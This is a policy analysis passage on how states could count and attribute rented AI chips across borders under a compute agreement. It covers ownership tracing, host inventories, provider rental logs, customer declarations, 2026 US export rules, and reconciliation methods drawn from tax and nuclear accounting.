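A university usually has no shareholders, so ownership tests do not work well. The simplest solution is to assign it to the state whose law established it or whose government supervises it. The nationality of its students and researchers shouldn't matter. A campus abroad would belong to the same state as the main university if the university's leadership controls the campus's computing budget, and otherwise to the state where it is located. US rules offer little guidance on universities, but hospitals are a useful comparison. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that BIS gave hospitals with blacklisted owners no special treatment. An exemption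 for universities would be equally hard to justify, since companies could run their work through universities to avoid the rules.

### The developer or the buyer of its output

Suppose a developer from state D rents 10,000 chips in Malaysia to run a chatbot. Customers in D account for 20 percent of the chatbot's use, customers in E for 50 percent and customers in F for 30 percent. The rented chips would count as follows.

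| Who counts as the user | State D | State E | State F |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The buyers of the output | 2,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |

Both rows add up to 10,000. But if D counted the developer as the user while E and F counted the buyers, the declarations would total 18,000.

There is a serious case for choosing the buyers' state. If a company in E uses the chatbot to design products or write software, E gets much of the benefit, and E's government may care little about who rented the chips. The US rule of November 2026 partly follows this reasoning. It applies to companies that rent chips and, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), to remote access used to train or supply models that Chinese companies receive. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture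 Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore advises companies to ask who "ultimately benefits" as well as who signed the contract.

For attribution, though, it is better to treat the developer as the customer. The developer decides which model runs on the chips and, unlike the buyers in E, could switch the same 10,000 chips from serving customers to training within a day. Counting the buyers would also let a developer get around a ceiling by giving away its chatbot abroad, which would lower its own state's total. It would also require data on where millions of users live, and users can disguise their location with a virtual private network.

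Customer declarations would not include purchases of AI output, so states could report very large purchases separately, in tokens or money. They could do this without converting the figures into chip counts, because converting them would bring back the double counting the rule is meant to prevent.

Some services that look like the sale of output are rentals. If a developer sets aside 1,000 chips to run a model for only one customer, that customer has reserved them and should count as their user. The same goes for training to order. If a Singaporean company trains a model to a Chinese customer's specifications and hands over the parameters, the customer gets what it would have gotten by renting the chips itself. But if the company trains its own model and sells answers from it to Chinese customers, the chips count for Singapore.

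The US rule also exempts some commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people, as long as they do not involve generative models. This exemption may be reasonable in an export rule that aims at particular uses, but an inventory should include the chips that run these systems because a company can switch them from recommending videos to training a language model.

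### How far to look through intermediaries

A workable rule has to trace the chips down to the company that uses them and then trace that company up to its parent.

1. Start with the customer on the provider's bill. If that company rents the capacity on, move to its customer, and continue until reaching a company that decides what the chips compute.
2. Stop there. Do not continue to people or companies that only buy the output.
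3. From the user, go up through every owner that has a majority of the votes or proven control. Stop at the first company that nobody controls.
4. Assign the chips to the state from which managers run that company. If a government controls it, assign them to that government's state.

Under this rule, the chain of control for the Malaysian servers runs from the company in Kuala Lumpur through its offshore parent and ends with the developer in China. For Tencent, the chain ends with Tencent itself, because its shareholders are too dispersed to control it.

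Tracing every small customer would be expensive and would hardly change the totals. An agreement could adopt the US rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s, and require full tracing only above it. According to Tan, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center. Both it and the developer in Malaysia would be well above the threshold. The threshold would have to apply to the combined total for all companies under one parent, and that total should cover every site and provider. Otherwise a developer could avoid full tracing by splitting its rentals, for example among ten subsidiaries that each rent 700 H100s.

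Smaller customers could be counted under the state of the reseller or provider that bills them, with the number of chips involved shown on a separate line. If that number grew large, states could lower the threshold.

Officials will sometimes be unable to trace a customer's owner, for instance because an offshore register conceals it. If they then assigned the chips to the state where the last identifiable company is registered, a developer could hide its owner and choose its nationality by registering that company in the state it preferred. Listing the chips as unassigned, along with that company's name and state of registration, is safer. The host state could not subtract the chips from its own total until someone identified the owner.

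Singapore and Malaysia might object that companies under their laws would count as Chinese because of shareholders abroad. The rule does not change which laws a company must obey, and Malaysia could still tax and regulate the company in Kuala Lumpur. But Malaysia would have to accept China's declaration of chips that a Malaysian company rents, and China would have to accept responsibility for a company outside its territory. If an agreement lets either government apply its own test, the totals will not match.

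## Collecting the three records

Even if states agree to count chip-hours, declare location and user in separate columns and trace every customer to its ultimate parent, someone still has to fill in the numbers. In Malaysia, this might be an official with a list of data centers. At the provider, it would be staff with access to contracts and machine logs. In China, it would be a ministry that sends companies a form.

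### The host inventory

The host inventory needs a line for each site and chip model, with the number of chips, their serial numbers, their owner, the building's operator and the date of the count. Owner and operator need separate fields. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in guidance on the AI Diffusion Rule that one company may own the data center, another may own the computing equipment, and still others may guard the building, protect the network or use the chips. It wanted the equipment's owner to apply for the special export status that the guidance covered. For an inventory, it is better to make the building's operator responsible, because it always has a presence in the host state. In a colocation site, the operator can't list chips that belong to its tenants, so the host state would also have to require tenants to report them to the operator.

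Few governments collect much of this information. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia makes. Malaysia has also required a permit since July 2025 for anyone who exports or transships American AI chips. With both sets of figures, officials could update an inventory between inspections:

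chips now = chips at the last count + arrivals − departures − chips scrapped

They would still need a first count to start from, and neither measure, as announced, identifies the customers.

Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use to a European database. The reports identify sites but not chip models. China's national platform monitors more than a thousand facilities, but officials have published only totals from it.

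The United States will soon have a good outside check on several host states. Its November 2026 rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add other countries. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. US officials should therefore have a license application or a report for most legal shipments of these chips to the six countries. They could compare these files with Malaysia's import figures if the two governments were willing to share them. But the files would not cover smuggled chips, most chips that arrived before the rule,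 or Chinese-made chips outside US jurisdiction.

Sales figures are less useful without a delivery address. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, and the country on an invoice may be far from the data center, as its Singapore billings showed. Serial numbers are better evidence. If the manufacturer's list shows a server in Johor that the Malaysian inventory doesn't include, officials can ask where it went.

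A site's power supply limits how many chips can run there at full load. One of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, and the B200 version about 14.3. Megaspeed was due to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia. If all of this power went to servers, the site could run about 54,000 H100s or 38,000 B200s at full load. The B200s would amount to about 96,000 H100e, so an official who knew only the power supply and assumed the chips were H100s could underestimate the computing speed by almost half. Electricity bills can't be used to cap the number of chips installed, because a bill might be low only because many chips are idle.

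Inspection settles most of these doubts for the buildings on the list. Inspectors don't have to open every server. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, and 5 percent of the servers are missing or contain a different model. If inspectors choose 60 servers at random, the chance that they find at least one false entry is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent.

The operator must not know in advance which servers inspectors will open, or it could move compliant ones into place. A sample of declared servers can't reveal undeclared ones in another building, so inspectors would also need a way to find unregistered sites, such as checking grid connections or satellite images.

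### What a provider's papers prove

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe in detail how cloud providers could keep records for governments. They propose four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. They compare these roles with the duties of airlines, which check passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board, and of banks, which must identify customers to prevent money laundering.

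Heim and colleagues base their case for record keeping largely on data that providers already collect to bill customers and maintain machines. They argue that a provider could probably use these data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the work took. The provider would need access to the customer's code and files to establish which data went into the training. A declaration of rented chips requires less information, because the count doesn't depend on what the chips computed.

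Each entry in a declaration must also name the site, which Heim and colleagues' proposal does not require. They wanted to find the companies behind the largest AI models, so they deliberately focused on the legal entities that own and operate data centers instead of the physical sites. To reconcile a rental with a host inventory, officials must also know which building the chips are in.

A provider's rental record has to be put together from contracts, invoices, scheduling logs and identity checks, each of which proves something different.

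A contract proves what the customer is entitled to. It gives the number of chips, the start date, the length of the lease and often the region, and may forbid subletting. But it doesn't prove that the provider delivered the chips, and large deals sometimes collapse, as Tencent's with Oracle reportedly did.

An invoice proves that the provider asked a particular company for money. The matching bank payment is stronger evidence because it also appears in the records of a bank that has no interest in the chip count. Invoices are poor evidence of how many chips were rented, though, because large customers often negotiate discounts or commit to spending a fixed amount on any of the provider's services, including storage and ordinary processors.

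A scheduling log, which the provider's software records as it assigns machines to customers, shows which account had which server and for what period. It is the only one of the four that links a customer account to a serial number, and so to a line in the host inventory. But the provider controls the log, and its engineers can falsify entries as easily as they can correct them, so an auditor would want daily or weekly copies that the provider can no longer change.

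Identity checks connect an account to a company and, if they are thorough, to that company's owners. A provider might collect an extract from the company register, the directors' names and a statement naming the ultimate parent. These documents can be authentic but misleading. For example, the Chinese developer in Malaysia could have shown a valid registration from Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors.

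The numbers in these papers can differ even when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose a customer signs a contract for 10,000 chips from 1 June. The provider delivers 8,000 on time and the other 2,000 ten days late, then credits the customer 120,000 chip-hours for equipment failures.

| Source | Chip-hours in June | Average over 720 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 7,200,000 | 10,000 chips |
| Scheduling log | 6,720,000 | 9,333 chips |
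| Invoice | 6,600,000 | 9,167 chips |

For reserved capacity, the log gives the correct count because it includes all the time the chips were set aside for the customer. The contract overstates that time and the invoice understates it. An agreement should name the log as the source of the count and use the contract and invoice to check it. Otherwise, a provider could report 10,000 chips while its customer reported 9,167 to its own government.

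An auditor can also check whether a provider has left a customer out. At each site, the chips assigned to customers in the log, the chips the provider uses internally and the idle or broken chips must add up to the number installed. To hide 2,000 rented chips, the provider would have to record them as idle or used internally. Power readings for those servers could show that chips recorded as idle ran at full load all month.

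A false claim of own use is harder to disprove, especially if the provider and the customer belong to the same group. Heim and colleagues write that an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by describing its compute as internal or by failing to list itself as a customer. A rental record should therefore have a line for the provider's own use and a line for each affiliate.

### How visibility depends on the service

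Providers sell computing in several forms, and the form determines how much the provider can see. In a managed service, the provider runs the software, and the customer sends it questions or training data. A virtual machine is a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer. In whole-server rental, often called bare metal, the customer gets the entire machine and installs its own operating system. In colocation, the customer also supplies the machine.

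| Service | What the provider can see | What it usually cannot see | Can it count the customer's chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The model, the length of each job, the number of tokens | What the customer does with the results | Only by dividing up shared chips |
| Virtual machine | Chips attached, start and stop times, network traffic, often the load | Programs and data inside the machine | Yes |
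| Whole server | Which server the customer has, its power use, network traffic and faults | Nearly everything inside the operating system | Yes |
| Colocation | Space, total power, network connections | The number and model of the chips, unless the tenant lists them | No |

The provider can see less of the customer's work further down the table, but its ability to count the customer's chips doesn't follow the same order. It can count them best for virtual machines and whole servers, where it sets aside particular chips for each customer. In a managed service, thousands of customers may send work to the same chips within a minute, so the provider has to calculate a chip count for each customer.

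This fits the limits of Heim and colleagues' proposal, which includes services that give customers flexible access to hardware and leaves out those that only offer a finished model. The earlier rule that a company buying tokens doesn't count as the user of the chips makes nearly the same distinction, so a provider wouldn't have to report the customers whose chips it can't count.

Large AI developers tend to rent whole servers, or buildings full of them, because they want control over the software and the network between the chips. This makes the chips easier to inventory. A provider that has leased out 15,000 chips for five years can report their number, model, building and customer from a single contract and its log, though it could say little about what the customer trains.

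The serious gap is colocation, where a tenant keeps its own chips in an operator's building. If a Chinese developer brought 5,000 of its own chips to a building in Johor, nobody would be renting out computing capacity, so no rental record would exist. The chips would appear in the host inventory only if the tenant told the operator about them. If the tenant were instead a cloud company that rented out its chips, the tenant would keep the rental record, not the operator. Officials who asked only the operator would learn the tenant's name and mistake the tenant for the customer. An agreement should require whoever rents out the chips to keep rental records, even if that company owns no building.

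### What US law makes companies record

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed a general duty for American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal followed a January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers, not AI chips. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend such checks to domestic customers with very large amounts of compute. Including domestic customers would suit an inventory, because a provider has to account for all the chips at a site, including those rented by companies from the host state. But ChinaTalk was still calling for a know-your-customer scheme in 2026, and companies' current duties come from export controls.

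The January 2026 rule covers exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives the conditions under which the bureau will consider an application case by case instead of presuming refusal. The exporter has to obtain a description of the recipient's customer checks and, if the recipient is a cloud company, a list of intended remote users. The list must include users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, and users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places.

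For tracking cross-border rental, this list names mostly the wrong customers. A cloud company in Shanghai would have to name all its intended Chinese customers, who rent chips at home and would not appear in any declaration of foreign rentals. It would also have to name a Russian customer, but not a Japanese or Brazilian one renting 10,000 chips. The rule is meant to keep the chips from military users and other prohibited parties, and a Japanese customer matters little for that purpose.

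The list of intended remote users also need not state how many chips each will have or for how long, and the text sets no schedule for updating it when customers change. A cloud company that trains models on the chips may not pass the parameters to a user missing from the license unless BIS agrees. This gives the company a reason to keep the list current, but BIS would have to find out about a breach. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certification by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It also estimates that the standard application takes 29.7 minutes to submit, which can hardly include the time needed to collect the names of a large cloud company's customers.

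In the application, the exporter has to tell BIS how many units of the same chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there, because exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of the computing power shipped to American customers. If the United States ever had to declare a host inventory, its officials could check it against these figures for each chip model.

The November rule, in force since 19 November 2026, goes much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a license when a company exports or transfers advanced chips knowing they will go into a data center that gives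 covered customers more than 12 million TPP of computing power. A covered customer has its headquarters or its ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers are linked when a network lets them share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If a provider rents 400 H100s to a Chinese customer in each of two buildings, it needs a license only if the buildings are linked, because the total of 800 then exceeds the threshold of about 758. A customer could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites without reaching the threshold anywhere, as long as no other covered customers used those sites, but a declaration would have to include all 7,000.

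The requirement can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a data center first rents its chips to Japanese companies and later switches to Chinese ones above the threshold, its owner or operator needs permission for the change. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original export. Providers therefore have to monitor their customers for as long as those customers use the chips.

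An exporter who wants to show that it had no "knowledge" of a restricted use must collect and keep records of the data center's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The records must cover whether companies or people from the listed countries own or control the customers, directly or indirectly, and whether they get access through an intermediary. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The exporter must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use would require permission.

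Data centers that already served covered customers above the threshold before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions." The applications could give BIS its first systematic list of large Chinese rentals, at least from providers that apply. Others may end the leases, or continue them and accept the risk. If BIS refuses most licenses, the remaining rentals will tend to be small, hidden or on chips outside US jurisdiction, and these are the hardest to record.

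Even complete files under the November rule would fall well short of a rental record. They are evidence that a company made inquiries before a shipment, and the published summaries don't suggest that they must include each customer's chip-hours. They concentrate on companies from the listed countries, so the file on a customer may end with the finding that the company is Japanese. They don't cover chips outside US jurisdiction. The files also stay with the exporter and the data center, or go to BIS, and neither Malaysia nor China has a right to see them.

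An agreement could still build on them. Once a data center has had to identify its customers' owners to get its next shipment of chips, it has done the most laborious part of compiling a rental record. Adding the site, the chip model and the chip-hours would mostly mean copying data from the scheduling log.

### Objections from operators and from Nvidia

An agreement between states would remove some of the objections to the November rule. WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets BIS regulate rentals, and points out that BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers from Congress. Malaysia or China wouldn't need that act to demand records from companies on their own territory, though the United States might need a new law to make American providers share their records with an international body.

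An agreement would have to deal with BIS's claim that its 2023 requirement already covered some rentals. National Law Review says the claim may surprise companies in China and Southeast Asia that had believed such rentals were legal. If BIS is right, a provider's rental records for 2024 are evidence against the provider, whose lawyers would advise it to hand over as little as possible. States could collect records only from a future date onward, or promise not to use them to prosecute earlier rentals. The promise would give officials better data, but any American administration would find it difficult to defend because it would look like an amnesty.

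Operators can also object that they can't know their customers' customers. A provider that rents servers to a reseller can ask for the reseller's customer list and require an answer in the contract, but it can't ensure the answer is true. A fair rule would hold the provider responsible for asking and for refusing service if it gets no answer, and the reseller responsible for what it says. Under the US threshold, operators with several sites may also have to decide whether to separate the machines that serve covered customers from the rest, which they wouldn't need to do for a declaration without that threshold.

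The objection about secrecy is stronger. A rental record shows how much capacity an AI developer has bought and when it expects to use it, which its competitors would like to know. Heim and colleagues also warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments. They hope that standards for protecting customers' data would reduce the problem. A foreign ministry that uses an American cloud might accept its provider counting the chips it rents but not describing the work it runs on them, which is another reason to limit the record to the few facts a declaration needs.

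Nvidia has fought several related measures. It attacked the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, as bureaucratic control over how American companies sell their products around the world. In August 2025, its chief security officer argued against building kill switches or backdoors into chips because hackers could exploit them. This is a serious argument against chips that outsiders can disable, but a weak one against a register of serial numbers, which doesn't change the chip and exposes only the register itself to attack. Nvidia also has a large commercial interest in selling to data centers with Chinese customers, which is a reason to be cautious about its objections but doesn't show that they are wrong.

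### The customer declaration

The customer state has no machines to inspect, so it would have to pass a law requiring its companies to report the chips they rent abroad, and then add up the reports.

The duty should fall on the ultimate parent and cover its whole group. A form could ask for the provider, host state, chip model, chip-hours, start and end of the lease, and the amount sublet to others. It should also ask which company in the group signed each contract, because officials would otherwise struggle to find the matching entry in a provider's record. Companies that hold fewer than about 758 H100s in total could be exempt, as in the earlier proposal for tracing customers.

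If the duty fell on each company separately, rentals through affiliates would not appear in the declaration. The developer that rented 300 servers in Malaysia used companies in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, and a Chinese law that applied only to companies registered in China would not cover either. The parent could truthfully answer that it had no contract with any foreign provider. A group-wide duty would require the parent to report the 2,400 chips, which it can do because it directs and funds its subsidiaries.

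Officials can check a company's answers against its consolidated accounts and its payments abroad. China is well placed to check the payments, since it controls the movement of money across its borders. But a payment is only a rough guide to the number of chips. If the developer pays $3.46 million for a 30-day month, that would rent about 2,400 chips at $2 per chip-hour but only about 1,600 at $3, so officials would need the price as well. And if the Malaysian company pays from money it earned or borrowed outside China, no payment crosses the Chinese border.

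Some companies would have difficulty completing the form even in good faith. A customer that rents virtual machines knows the region and usually the chip model, but it may not know whether the provider moved the customer's work between buildings. If the region lies within one country, such a move doesn't affect the declaration, which needs only the host state.

The November rule gives companies another reason to conceal what they rent. If a Chinese developer declares 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, and the provider has no license, US officials would learn where to look. The provider might face restrictions, and the developer could lose its chips. The developer would then be worse off giving its own government an honest answer than a false one, unless the agreement kept the declarations out of export enforcement. The Chinese government would have the same worry about declaring its national total.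 This is probably the most serious obstacle to customer declarations from China, and better forms would not reduce it.

### To whom the provider should report

Providers could send their records to the host state, to their own home state or to a body the parties set up together. The host state can use them most directly. Malaysian officials, for example, could compare a provider's log with the servers in the building on the same day, and they have power over the site even when the provider is foreign. But each host state sees only its own part of a customer's rentals. If a developer rented 700 chips in each of ten countries, each might consider its share too small to trace.

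The provider's home state can add up rentals across countries. Since the main American cloud providers have about 80 percent of the world's advanced AI compute by King's estimate, one office in Washington could assemble most of the data. It could also punish a provider that filed false reports. China would object to its main rival collecting the rental data on Chinese companies and reporting it to everyone else. Washington would have the same objection to China collecting the records of Chinese cloud companies.

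A joint body would avoid both problems and could tell when the same customer appears in several countries' records. But it would need a treaty, a staff and permission to hold the commercial secrets of most of the world's large AI developers. A single leak could expose all those secrets. It would also depend on national governments to compel providers to answer.

Tax authorities have dealt with a similar choice. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, adopted the Common Reporting Standard in 2014 to help governments find money that their residents keep abroad. More than 100 jurisdictions take part. A bank asks each new customer where they are resident for tax and checks whether the answer is plausible given its other records. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank generally has to identify the people who control it. Once a year, the bank reports customers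 who are resident abroad to the tax authority of the country where it operates. That authority passes the data to the customers' home countries.

Suppose a German keeps an account at the Singapore branch of a Swiss bank. The branch reports to Singapore, and Singapore sends the report to Germany, where officials can compare it with the customer's tax return. Switzerland isn't involved, because a foreign branch reports where it is located. Under the same arrangement for rented chips, an American provider would report its Johor site to Malaysia, and Malaysia would tell China what Chinese companies rent there.

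The bank's report gives the account balance at the end of the year and the interest, dividends and other income during the year. A rental record should likewise combine a count on a fixed date with a total for the period. The banks' reporting schedule would be too slow for AI chips. Tax authorities have nine months after the end of the year to exchange the reports, while China's official computing capacity grew by about 18 percent in the first three months of 2026. Quarterly reports, due within a month, would be more useful.

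In a 2021 special report, the European Court of Auditors examined tax exchanges in the EU, including the exchange of bank data under this standard. It concluded that the legal framework was sound, but that the information was of limited quality and member states made too little use of it. Authorities did little to check whether the banks' reports were complete and accurate before sending them abroad.

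The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, a similar American law, is an even closer parallel to the problem of rented chips because two parties report the same account. Foreign banks report accounts that belong to Americans, and many of those Americans also have to report them on their own tax forms. In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office found that the tax service had trouble matching the two reports because taxpayer identification numbers were missing or wrong. A year earlier, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration had concluded that the service was still not ready to enforce the law after spending nearly $380 million.

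The lesson for compute is to issue the identification numbers first. Every ultimate parent above the threshold should have one number, which its subsidiaries use in every contract with a provider and every report to a government. A provider could then reject a large order that lacks a valid number, much as a bank may refuse to open an account for someone who won't state a tax residence. Checking each number by hand is feasible because large rentals involve perhaps hundreds of customers, compared with more than 100 million bank accounts.

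The comparison with tax fails in one respect. Germany wants to know about its resident's account in Singapore because it can tax the income. Under a compute ceiling, China would have no such interest in learning that its companies rent more than it declared. If Malaysia sent its data only to China, both governments could ignore a discrepancy, and no other party would notice. The data therefore also have to reach someone who would object if the total were too low.

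The best arrangement is probably for the provider to send one report for each site to the host state and a copy to a joint body. The host state would check the report against its inventory and pass the relevant lines to each customer state. The joint body would add up each customer's chips across all hosts, and it could receive coded customer numbers instead of names. Neither the host state nor a customer state could then change the provider's report without detection, because the joint body's copy would differ.

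Governments may still refuse to send such data to partners they don't trust. In 2018, Switzerland withheld bank data from Cyprus and Romania because the two countries did not yet meet standards for confidentiality and data security. The United States has never joined the Common Reporting Standard and relies on its own law, under which it generally receives more information than it gives. If it took the same position on compute, the joint body could still get reports from American providers' foreign sites through the host states, but none from data centers in the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are.

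## Matching the records

Once a month's host inventory, rental records and customer declarations have arrived, officials have to compare them, preferably at the joint body. The order of the steps matters because an error in an early step carries over into the later ones.

### The procedure

1. Convert the three records to one unit and one period. Dividing chip-hours by the hours in the month gives an average number of chips, and each chip model keeps its own line.
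2. At each site, add the provider's rented chips to its idle ones, treating its own use as a rental to itself. The sum must equal the host's count.
3. Group the rented chips by customer state, using each customer's ultimate parent.
4. Compare each group with the number that the customer state declared for the same host state.
5. Correct the differences that have a known cause, and record the evidence for each correction.
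6. Report the remainder in chips and as a percentage.

The physical check in step 2 comes early because it doesn't depend on who the customers are. If a provider accounts for only 96,000 of the 100,000 chips that the host counted, officials should look for the other 4,000 before they question any customer state, because the missing chips might belong to that state's companies.

A provider can still pass this check by listing rented chips as idle. To make this harder, Baker and colleagues suggest using secured computers to check whether a data center's declared work adds up to the total that power meters and other sensors indicate.

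### An illustrative month

State A from the earlier three-state example declares 100,000 chips for June, all of one model, and the number does not change during the month. The providers report an average of 90,000 rented and 10,000 idle. Over June's 720 hours, that is 64.8 million rented chip-hours and 7.2 million idle ones. The total of 72 million equals what 100,000 chips provide in that time, so the physical check passes.

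The provider's rented and idle figures have to be either both averages or both counts on the same day. In this example, a lease of 4,000 idle chips began on 16 June, reducing the number of idle chips from 12,000 to 8,000. On 30 June, 92,000 chips were rented and 8,000 were idle, which also makes 100,000. An official who added the 92,000 rented on 30 June to the monthly average of 10,000 idle would get 102,000, which is more than the buildings contain.

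Grouped by customer state, the rented chips average 25,000 for A's own firms, 45,000 for B's and 20,000 for C's. But B declares only 38,000 chips in A.

| Chips in A used by B's firms | Number |
|---|---|
| Providers' average | 45,000 |
| B's declaration | 38,000 |
| Difference | 7,000 |
| Rented through a reseller registered in A | 4,000 |
| Lease that began on 16 June | 2,000 |
| Unexplained | 1,000 |

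The reseller had given the provider its customer list, so the provider correctly reported 4,000 of the chips under B. But B's form asked companies about their contracts with providers, and the reseller's customers had none.

The 2,000 come from the lease that began on 16 June. Its 4,000 chips ran for half the month, so they average 2,000 in the provider's record. B counted on 1 June, before the lease began, and declared none of them. If B had counted on 30 June, it would have declared all 4,000, which is 2,000 more than the provider's average.

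The remaining 1,000 chips are 2.2 percent of the provider's 45,000, 2.6 percent of B's original declaration and 1 percent of all the chips in A, so a report should always state what the percentage refers to. The remainder is also a net figure, so it could result from one of B's firms declaring 2,000 chips too many and another declaring 3,000 too few.

Officials should keep the original figures and enter the corrections beside them. B's line would then show 38,000 declared, 6,000 added by corrections and 44,000 in total. The reseller's customer list and its customers' contracts support the first correction, and the start date in the provider's log supports the second. A correction without such evidence makes the remainder look smaller without accounting for any of it.

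Trade statistics have a close parallel to the reseller in re-exports, which are products that a country imports and then exports again without much processing. According to the OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026), the semiconductor exports to Mexico that the United States reported for 2024 differed by about $10.2 billion from the imports Mexico reported from the United States. The US figures included semiconductors made elsewhere that only passed through the United States. In line with international guidelines, US officials recorded Mexico as the destination of these goods, while Mexican officials recorded the country that made them as the origin.

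When a country reports the value, origin and destination of its re-exports, the OECD's statisticians reassign them to the country that made the goods. If the origin is missing, they infer the most likely one from patterns of trade. For hubs such as Singapore, they sometimes have to infer the re-exports as well. Only about 30 percent of countries report the value and destination of re-exports, and only around 20 percent also give the origin.

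For chips, officials should make this correction only if the reseller or its customers have supplied the names. An inferred customer may be good enough for a table of world trade, but it's a poor basis for telling B that its firms rented 4,000 chips.

### Serial numbers and quantities

The host inventory and the provider's log both contain serial numbers, so officials can match them chip by chip and catch errors that don't show up in the totals. Suppose inspectors count 10,000 chips at a site and the provider's log also lists 10,000, but 400 serial numbers appear only in the inventory and another 400 only in the log. The provider may have moved 400 registered chips to a building that isn't on A's list and put unregistered ones in their place.

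Matching by serial number also produces false alarms, since technicians replace broken chips and clerks mistype numbers. If technicians replaced 1 percent of A's chips in June, 1,000 old serial numbers would disappear and 1,000 new ones would appear. Providers would have to log every replacement.

Serial numbers are little use for checking B's declaration, because B's firms usually don't know them. In a pooled cloud, the provider's software may also move a customer's work to different machines every day. A firm that always has 1,000 chips from a pool of 10,000 might use most of the chips in the pool over a month. The comparison should therefore use the firm's total chip-hours, which remain 720,000 however often its work moves.

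Nuclear accountants match quantities for a similar reason. Australia sells uranium on conditions such as peaceful use, and the uranium is said to carry an obligation to Australia. But processing plants mix uranium from many countries, and nobody can tell afterwards which atoms were Australian. The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* sets out two principles for handling this. Under equivalence, a quantity equal to the Australian uranium counts as Australian, whichever atoms it contains. Under proportionality, if 30 percent of the uranium that went into a mixture was Australian, 30 percent of what comes out counts as Australian.

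Two plants can exchange obligations without moving the uranium. If one plant has uranium with an Australian obligation and the other has the same amount and type without one, they can transfer the obligation by changing their records. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Material* (2016) reports 817 such exchanges in the United States between October 2003 and November 2015. Commercial facilities carried out 802 of them, mainly because their customers wanted uranium with particular obligations and shipping it is expensive and risky.

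Both facilities report each exchange to a national database, where 74 types of automatic check compare the two reports. At least once a year, the database's staff also compare its balances with each facility's inventory, and they compare the national totals with partner countries' records. GAO found that the two facilities had submitted nearly identical information for all 817 exchanges. The dates differed in five exchanges between 2004 and 2009, and nobody noticed because the database did not yet have an effective check on dates.

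The system was worse at preventing facilities from passing on obligations they did not have. Of the 169 US facilities with obligated material, 17 had shown a negative balance at some time. Officials attributed 11 of these cases to short reporting delays, because the sender must report within one business day but the recipient has ten days. In one of the 11, however, the negative balance lasted 18 months, through three reconciliations. Officials later introduced a report that monitors each facility's balance, according to a GAO update from June 2019.

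A monthly average can conceal overselling, because a provider that promises 5,000 more chips than it has for one week may have plenty of idle ones for the rest of the month. Officials should therefore run the physical check for each day in the provider's log.

Counting by quantity works for pooled chips as long as they are all the same model. If B's firms use 45 percent of the chip-hours in a pool of 10,000 H100s, proportionality assigns them 4,500 chips, regardless of which ones they used. The nuclear rules do not allow a plant to replace enriched uranium with natural uranium, and chips need a similar restriction.

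The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes facilities report enriched uranium in four classes, divided at 5, 20 and 80 percent enrichment (NRC, 2022). For chips, each model is the equivalent of a class, because 1,000 H20s cannot substitute for 1,000 B200s.

Chips also have to be in the same host state to be interchangeable in the records. Counting a chip in Indonesia in place of one in Malaysia would leave B's total unchanged, but neither host inventory would match. Location within a country can also matter, since 1,000 chips in one cluster are usually better for training than 1,000 spread over 50 sites. That difference would appear in the provider's record but not in B's declaration.

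States should not copy the exchange of obligations. Two plants can agree to transfer an obligation because it restricts what people may do with uranium in the future, whereas which company used a chip in June is a fact about the past. If providers could exchange users on paper, a firm from B could assign 5,000 of the chips it used to a firm from C, whose state was further below its ceiling. Even the nuclear industry cannot always exchange obligations on paper. Slides from a US conference (Department of Energy, 2013) list as a current problem that partners do not always accept uranium as interchangeable, so a plant may have to receive the material itself before it can pass on the obligation.

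The best approach is to match the host inventory with the provider's log by serial number, and the provider's log with the customer declaration by quantity.

### Why statisticians balance their tables

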